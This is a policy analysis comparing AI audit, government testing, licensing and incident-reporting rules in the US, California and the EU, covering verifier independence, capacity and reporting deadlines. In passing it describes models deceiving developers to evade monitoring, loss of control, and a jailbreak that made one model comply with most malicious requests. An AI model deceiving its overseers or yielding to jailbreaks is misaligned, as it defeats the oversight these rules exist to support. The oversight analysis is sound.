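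The Under Secretary could also order an ad hoc assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer made the corrections, or examine a significant change in risk, for example after an incident or a substantial modification.

The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first licence goes to one that can take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the first licence followed six months after the rules, developers would have until about the end of 2028, and the first report could arrive as late as mid-2029.

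### How much risk a verifier may accept

The IVO judges whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Taken literally, this is a calculation of expected value. Suppose a model should bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the mitigation is acceptable. If a second verifier puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the mitigation is unacceptable. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

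The definition also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risk. A model could pass because it is very profitable, even if most of the people it endangers have never used it.

Regulations could narrow these differences by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, went further in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. As written, the July bill meets the demand for audits but only partly meets the demand for standards, because each IVO proposes its own methods and the Under Secretary approves them.

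### Redactions, lost licences and lawsuits

The public version of an IVO's report can omit information where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, privacy, public safety, national security or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last exception is broad because an adequacy assessment is largely about those mechanisms, so a developer could remove most of the report's substance and still give a valid reason for each cut.

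If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full text. Journalists and researchers have no right to such a review. The bill also exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, it has lost its independence or its methods have become obsolete. The same applies if a model it verified turns out to have lacked acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

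That exception is fair, but it encourages IVOs to make too many recommendations. An IVO that makes 200 has protected itself against many later failures, but the developer can't tell which ten matter. Requiring the IVO to rank its recommendations would help.

A licensed IVO is immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it has assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. If a negligent IVO overlooked a flaw that led to $2 billion in property damage, the property owners could not recover anything from the IVO.

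Few organisations would take the work without some protection from lawsuits, since a testing firm with 50 employees could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But the fear of being sued helps keep financial auditors careful. The bill's section on verifiers sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for IVOs, so the main deterrent for IVOs is losing their licence. Capping damages at a multiple of the IVO's fee would keep the work insurable while still making negligence expensive.

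### What changed in the revised bill

The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. The sponsors turned its core into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, a pace that the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject.

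Representative Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still relies on IVOs and still sets no binding federal safety standards, so the verifiers' judgment matters more. Trahan is still in talks with Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July bill. The MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

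### Audits in California and the EU

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act closely resembles one that California nearly adopted. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, assessed internal controls and signed a report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. California's later law, SB 53, does not require audits because legislators removed a requirement planned for 2030.

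In the EU, the Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security. The Code does not require an audit of the company, and the AI Office, a public body, judges the company's safety framework.

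Besides the exemption for similarly safe models, the Code exempts a developer that starts looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase their number. A company could advertise for 20 days on terms that no good evaluator would accept, then go ahead without one. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem. Its duty starts a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence, even if that IVO can serve only one of several developers, and the bill does not exempt the others.

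### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the only one of these arrangements that would put auditors into American companies soon. Its six signatories are to have internal monitoring teams and external auditors in place by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before the control standards are due, so the auditors will at first have to use their own criteria or the companies' frameworks. A signatory that misses a deadline faces no penalty. In the letter it signed two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

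Still, the accord could provide useful evidence before Congress acts. The FRONTIER Act's slow start is hard to justify if six companies can find credible auditors in three months. But if they hire firms that have never tested a frontier model, legislators will know they have to help build the profession first.

| Rule | What the outsider does | How often | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
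| SB 1047 (California) | Audits compliance with the bill's safety duties | Yearly, from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU Code | Tests the model | For each full assessment, with two exemptions | Voluntary means of complying with the AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Audits compliance with the developer's framework | Yearly | Bill (July version) |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Assesses whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Continuously, with a report at least every 6 months | Bill (July version) |
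| White House accord | Audits the company's safety work | First auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, no penalties |

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

In all of these schemes, the developer chooses the outside verifier or auditor. An auditor who displeases the client may lose the next contract, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions it.

Financial auditors have long faced conflicts of interest. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect their work. Companies still pay their own auditors. The board found that the auditor had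 not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

The FRONTIER Act's rule against financial interests may not stop a compliance auditor from also selling advice or security services to the developer. The bill leaves conflicts of interest among IVOs to the regulations. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the July bill a meaningful step forward but argued that it lacks truly independent verification.

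An IVO would also depend on very few clients. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a single listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years. If there were five very large developers, even an IVO that worked for all of them at equal fees, with no other income, would get 20% of its fees from each, and it would need seven such clients to stay below 15%. A big accounting firm could easily stay below 15% because it has thousands of other clients, but a specialist testing group could not.

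The best experimental evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then cut their emissions.

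AI safety is harder to check than chimney smoke, which a second team can measure again, because no instrument measures catastrophic risk. A second team can still repeat a hacking test or count how many planted conversations a filter catches. The July bill already lets the Under Secretary order such repeats. The bill could copy the other two reforms by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from a levy on developers. It already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration, which is a model for such a levy.

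### Competition between verifiers

Supporters of the July bill expect competition to improve the verifiers' work. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that the bill avoids fixing one testing method in law. Verifiers can develop better methods, but all must meet the same public standard, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice.

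This is a good argument against writing tests into a statute. If a law from early 2026 had required testing on The Last Ones, a hacking range, it would already need amending, because models had nearly mastered the range by the end of the year. The argument is weaker on incentives, because customers choose between verifiers and may want a lenient one.

Credit ratings show how independent auditing can go wrong. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

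Catastrophes are rare, so they would reveal little about which IVOs are careless. This weakens the deterrent Fathom would point to, which is that a careless IVO risks losing its licence. If a badly assessed model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, an IVO that assesses five such models would work for about 20 years, on average, before one of them caused a catastrophe. By then, careful IVOs might have lost their clients to it. To find poor work before then, the Under Secretary would have to repeat assessments.

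Rules on switching verifiers would also help. A publicly listed US company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the old auditor. The July bill sets no minimum term for engaging an IVO and does not require a developer to explain why it changed verifiers. A developer that had received two bad reports could therefore hire a more lenient IVO for the next one. The government would have the earlier reports, because the IVO sends them directly, but the new IVO would not automatically get them.

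Competition among IVOs would be most useful if developers did not choose their own IVOs. The Under Secretary could give more assignments to those whose findings are most often confirmed when someone repeats their tests, and IVOs would then compete on accuracy.

### Access and reliable records

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposed four assurance levels to describe how much trust an audit deserves. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems at the lowest level to continuous verification at the highest, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

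An IVO would work continuously, as at the highest level, but it would depend on the developer for its information. It would have to know what to request and trust that the answer was complete, so an honest mistake by the developer would be enough to make it miss a problem. An IVO that received only the transcripts Anthropic searched in July 2026 would have missed the January incident, just as the company did.

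Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to the transcripts it had overlooked, so outside scrutiny did eventually help. An independent verification organization (IVO) should therefore ask the developer for an inventory of every place it keeps logs, and compare that inventory with independent figures such as the computing time each team used.

Germer also criticises the July bill for not requiring records made at the time of the events. If a developer writes down its reasons for releasing a model only when the IVO asks six months later, the IVO cannot tell what the developer knew when it released the model. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years, but that does not cover records nobody made or logs the developer had already deleted.

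The simplest remedy is for the developer to file a dated record of each release decision, with the test results, before the model goes into use. It could store the record with an outside party or publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The IVO could confirm months later that the record was genuine without any secrets having left the company.

### How many verifiers there are

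Few organisations can do this work. METR, Irregular and Apollo Research have tested frontier models as third parties, but none was set up as a licensed assessor of a company's whole risk management, which also includes governance, monitoring and correcting faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar plan, points out that a system of private assessors has to be built from scratch. It suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

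As a rough estimate, suppose an IVO runs ten evaluations of a developer's models every six months, and each takes two people 20 business days. That is 400 person-days, or about three full-time testers. If the rest of the assessment takes four times as much work as the evaluations, the IVO needs 15 people for each developer, or 75 for all five. A country can find 75 people, but a market that small could support perhaps three or four IVOs, which is too few for strong competition.

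A shortage of skilled people is the harder constraint. Those best able to bring out a frontier model's full ability often work for the developers, recently did, or own shares in them. IVOs will struggle to find anyone who can spot a weak test if the regulations exclude all these people, but if the regulations admit them freely, an assessor may be judging former colleagues' work or hoping to join the company. A reasonable compromise would be to let former employees work as assessors after selling their shares, but bar them from assessing their old employer for two years and from joining any developer within a year after assessing it.

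Supporters can answer that government evaluators would face the same shortage and could probably pay less. They can also argue that several private bodies are harder for one administration to influence than a single agency. Fathom's point about keeping methods current is not a reason to prefer private verifiers, though, because a government evaluator can also update its tests without a new law.

The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The first report is due within a year of enactment, when there may be only one IVO or none. Congress could get better information sooner by asking the six companies in the White House accord which auditors they approached, which ones refused and why.

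## Testing and approval by government

Government staff can do part of this checking themselves. At a minimum, an office can read the test results that developers send it. It can also run its own tests, or require its approval for a model to be released or stay in use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a gradual path on which developers share their results, outside bodies later run their own tests, and regulators eventually decide which models developers may release. The United States has not followed that path. It dropped compulsory reporting in January 2025, and by the summer of 2026 the White House was deciding who could use some new models, without a licensing law.

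### What each role requires

| Role | Staff | Computing | Security clearance | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving results | A few specialists who can recognise a weak test | Secure storage | Only for classified results | None |
| Running tests | Dozens of engineers and risk experts | Enough for long, repeated runs; a classified facility for some weapons tests | For weapons tests and work with intelligence agencies | Versions with and without safeguards, and the model's written reasoning |
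| Approving release or use | The testers, plus lawyers and officials to decide cases and hear appeals | As for testing, with spare capacity for busy months | As for testing | As for testing, before release and after each important change |

An office that only receives results is cheap to run, but it depends on what developers send. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, audit reports under the July FRONTIER Act would go to the Under Secretary of Commerce, the Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in. A bad report is harder to ignore when several officials receive it, but none of them could tell whether a test was sound without running it again.

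Security clearance matters most when testing AI models for weapons knowledge. A private tester can't reliably grade a model's answers about nuclear weapon design because the correct answers are secret. Anthropic has therefore let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, test its models since 2024.

The Institute for Security and Technology counts classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers among the government's advantages in testing AI models. But it finds that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent.

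### Compulsory reporting from 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required AI developers to report to the US government "on an ongoing basis" on their training plans, their protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

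In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. A developer would have reported any training run above the threshold that it was carrying out or planned to start within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for the next seven quarters.

The proposal would have required developers to report even if nothing had gone wrong, and to cover models still in training. Most of the duties in force today begin later, at release or after an incident. The proposal was weak because it set no standard for the tests, so a developer could have reported poor tests every quarter.

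A new president can immediately end a duty that rests only on an executive order. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it and before the department had finalized the proposal.

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, by agreement with their developers. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is a lot for a government testing body. But a developer can refuse access or offer it too late, and the Institute cannot stop a release.

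The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the Commerce Department. News agencies now call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models before and after release. Access after release makes retesting possible, but these agreements are also voluntary.

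CAISI is much smaller than the British institute. *Check Before Launch*, a Third Way policy paper that argues for compulsory vetting, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes that as too little to assess models systematically.

A rough estimate supports this. If five developers each released six significant models a year, and each model needed ten evaluations that each took two people 20 business days, testing would take 12,000 person-days a year, or about 55 full-time testers. At $300,000 each, including overheads, the testers would cost more than $16 million a year, excluding computing and secure buildings.

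Developers also tend to release models around the same time. A 30-day review has about 21 business days, so the evaluator would have to run all ten evaluations of each model at once, using 20 people per model. The 55 testers could handle two models at a time. If four developers finished models in the same month, the evaluator would need 80 testers.

The government could lower these numbers by exempting small variants of models it has already tested, as the EU Code does, or by concentrating on risks where it knows something private testers don't. The second seems the better use of a small budget.

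### How the White House came to control releases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June 2026. The order asks developers to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Commentary in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* noted that the voluntary review would last 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and that the administration was classifying the details. It predicted that the order would become the basis for a licensing system.

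The government soon began restricting releases. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" federal ban that month on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

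By July the administration was dictating which companies could have access to the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, because a government that chooses a model's first customers controls most of the release even without formally approving it.

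The administration finished a written framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least one American developer could still share a model with a foreign government.

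The secrecy is a serious problem for continuing duties because outsiders can't tell whether a developer needs a new review after fine-tuning a model or giving it new tools, or whether the government ever checks a model again. The system also has no statute behind it, so a developer that refused to cooperate could challenge it in court. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make rules of great economic importance.

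### The EU's power to evaluate a model at any time

The EU does not approve models before release. The provider submits its Model Report but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models. It can do so to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

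These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. No Article 92 evaluation appears to be public so far, though the article doesn't require the Office to announce one.

This power suits continuing oversight better than a pre-release review does, because the Office can use it at any time after a model's release. Its main limit is again capacity. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to provide about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including evaluations, which suggests that it did not expect its own staff to do all the work.

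### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the companies

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

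Evaluators inside a company can watch a test as it happens, look for logs that nobody thought to send them, and examine a model without moving its weights to another building. Because they stay after the model is released, they are also well placed to repeat a test when the model or its tools change.

Government evaluators stationed at an AI company risk coming to see things as the company does. Rotating them would partly address this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and its policy has been to move them after at most seven years at one site. AI evaluators would need a much shorter limit, since a frontier developer could offer them a far better-paid job at any time.

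Requiring tests before internal deployment would close the gap in the EU's rules for models that never leave the company. But developers save many intermediate versions of a model during training, and researchers may try several of them in a week, so the rules would have to define when such a trial becomes deployment. A workable criterion might be whether the model can act on the company's real code or systems, because from that point it can do damage.

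Other duties in the draft would apply continuously. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on inputs such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can meter computing power. A limit on capabilities requires a test that stays the same for years without becoming too easy. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed way to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track the extent to which AI systems research and develop their successors on their own. CAISI would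 need such a record before it could enforce a limit on growth.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says that the plan includes civil penalties for violations and lets states adopt stronger rules. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If an AI ability doubled every three months, it would grow 64-fold during those 18 months.

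The alternatives are no faster. If Congress passed both bills on 1 January 2027, most of the SAFE AI Act would apply from July 2028, and very large developers might have until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier under the July FRONTIER Act. Recruiting and clearing evaluators takes time under any law. Congress could shorten the wait by funding CAISI's recruitment now, starting with access and testing, and adding the binding standards later.

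### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) argues that the law should require every AI company to have truly independent monitors inside it. Under his MONITOR Act, private IVOs would assess advanced models, and no developer could release one without the government's final approval. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the administration's current practice.

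Putting that practice into law would be an improvement, because a statute is public and developers can appeal to a court. Splitting the work would also reduce the number of testers the government has to employ. But officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a poor IVO report, especially if developers choose and pay their own IVOs.

A government licence should apply to a particular version of an AI system with particular tools and safeguards, and lapse when any of these changes substantially. It also needs an expiry date. With a six-month licence, for example, the developer would have to supply new evidence twice a year, and the government could refuse renewal without having to prove an emergency.

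The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, reviews major changes to them, and can order repairs to planes already in service. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Anthropic proposed regulating AI this way in June, with the government able to block or reverse deployments that fail the tests.

### Who has to prove what

Tests often end without a clear answer, as in August, when OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. Under an approval regime, the developer has to wait until the evidence satisfies the regulator. Belfield suggests that an unsatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. If the government can only block a model, the developer can go ahead unless officials show that the model is dangerous.

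A government's power to block an AI model can be strong or almost useless, depending on the evidence officials need to use it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act defines as catastrophic (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

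The word "imminent" in the draft is difficult to apply because a test can show that a model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen, but not that anyone is about to make one. Read strictly, the draft could leave the government unable to act on an alarming test result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal would protect developers from politically motivated blocks, as a high bar does, but with less risk to safety.

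OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would require a CAISI test before release but give CAISI no power to block the model. If CAISI missed the deadline for finishing the test, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a shortage of reviewers would delay releases, so developers would have a reason to support a larger budget.

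The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release and to hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require models to pass the tests, so a developer that took part could release its model whatever the results. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress extended it.

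The bill's most useful feature is its choice of the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and so already has supercomputers and thousands of scientists with security clearances. CAISI would need years to acquire these. It could set the standards while the laboratories ran the classified tests.

| Design | Who tests | Condition for release | When the government can stop a model |
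|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts it appoints, at any time | Model Report; no approval | After finding a serious risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | Taking part in the testing programme | If the developer does not take part |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | A test, unless the deadline passes first | The evaluator has no power to block |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Registered private evaluators | No approval | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause |
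| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests and binding standards, for internal use too | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | IVOs | Government approval | By refusing approval |

### Independence and political control

A government evaluator's main advantage over an IVO is that it doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract. It does depend on politicians, though, and CAISI shows how much that can matter. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped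 publishing its research.

None of this proves that anyone changed a test result. But if CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether it treats a company close to the administration like any other. Political control is also more dangerous in an approval regime than in a testing programme. Pressure on a tester can distort a report, but an official who controls approvals can keep a rival's product off the market.

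Secrecy adds to that risk. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observes that the large companies have read the White House framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the list of covered models, the standard for approval or the deadline for a decision.

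A law can reduce these problems by giving the evaluator's director a fixed term and requiring written reasons for each decision. The Institute for Security and Technology also recommends public consultation before the evaluator changes a binding rule. An evaluator that can revise its standards freely is open to influence from the most technically skilled party, usually a developer. Consultation slows changes, so it suits the standards better than the individual tests, which have to change several times a year.

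### Delay and open-weight models

Stratfor warns that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The longer a review takes, the further a developer falls behind competitors that face no review. If an ability doubles every three months, those competitors improve it by about 26% during a 30-day review and double it during a 90-day one. A review that applies equally to all American developers has little effect on their positions relative to one another.

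A review before external release also lets the developer keep using the model for its own research, so progress inside the company hardly slows. The SAFE AI Act would delay internal use too, which would slow progress more but also cover the risks of internal use.

Approval works worst for models with public weights, because withdrawing a licence doesn't recall copies people have already downloaded. Nearly all the protection has to come from testing before release.

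*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the White House's framework would exempt lower-cost open models. This spares small developers a review they may not be able to afford, but a model's price is not a reliable sign of how dangerous it is. A short, free test of dangerous abilities, with a full review only for models that score high on it, would protect small developers without ignoring the risk.

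An American approval requirement can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, but anyone can test the model afterwards. CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Congress could use such results to bar American cloud companies from hosting a dangerous model. This would keep most businesses from using it, but people could still run it on private computers.

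## Reporting what is found and acting on it

A bad result from testing or monitoring a model helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The rules set their shortest deadlines for incidents, and usually give the developer weeks or months after a failed test or a rise in risk.

### What makes a finding reportable

If a test shows that a model can now help novices make a dangerous pathogen, neither California's SB 53 nor the July FRONTIER Act requires the developer to report that result at once. It would appear in the public report on the model's release, or in the next summary of risk from internal use, which may be three months away. Under the EU Code, the result would undermine the developer's safety argument, so the developer would have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time.

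Only the FRONTIER Act sets a fixed deadline for reporting a rise in risk that has not yet caused an incident. When a developer's independent verification organization (IVO) no longer stands by a favourable finding, it has seven days to tell the government.

Incidents have the most detailed rules. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
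- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

California's definition covers the same four, but according to Kodama and Chen's summary, stolen weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A company whose model weights are stolen would therefore not have to report the theft to California until someone is hurt. This is a poor rule because a warning is most useful before the thieves have used the model.

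The EU Code defines reportable incidents by the harm involved, including damage to mental health, property, the environment and fundamental rights. It therefore covers many events far less severe than a catastrophe in the American sense. Providers must report an incident if they know or reasonably suspect that their model led to the harm, directly or indirectly. They don't have to file separate reports on near misses, which Samwald and colleagues define as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

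The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records in 2026 show how far the definitions differ. Nobody was hurt, so California's definition would probably not cover them. The Code probably would, because it counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether the FRONTIER Act would cover them depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add language on containing models after a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

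### Deadlines and what starts them

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
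| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| SB 53 (California) | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| SB 53 (California) | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Discovering that the incident poses this risk |
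| RAISE Act (New York) | Much as in California | 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it (2025 text) |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Discovering the incident |

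New York changed its law after the legislature passed the 2025 text, and the governor's office has described the 72-hour reporting period as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A careful developer would plan for the period to start earlier than that. Illinois's SB 315 uses definitions close to California's, but its deadline could still differ, since New York borrowed most of California's law and then cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

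The verb in a reporting rule can move the deadline by nearly a week. Suppose a log shows on Monday that a large file has left the company's network. At noon on Tuesday an engineer matches the file to a frontier model's weights, and the following Monday a forensic firm confirms the theft. By Tuesday the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that the weights were stolen, so its FRONTIER Act report is due at noon on Friday, even if no manager has yet concluded this. The Code's five days probably start on Tuesday too, because suspicion is enough to trigger them. If a rule instead applied when a company "discovers" a theft, the company's lawyers could argue that the clock didn't start until the forensic firm reported six days later.

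The July bill uses both standards. Its 72-hour deadline runs from a reasonable belief and its 24-hour deadline from discovery, so the urgent report could fall due after the ordinary one. The 72-hour duty also applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour clause. A developer could warn the local police of an impending attack and then argue that it owed no report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Congress could fix this by requiring both reports.

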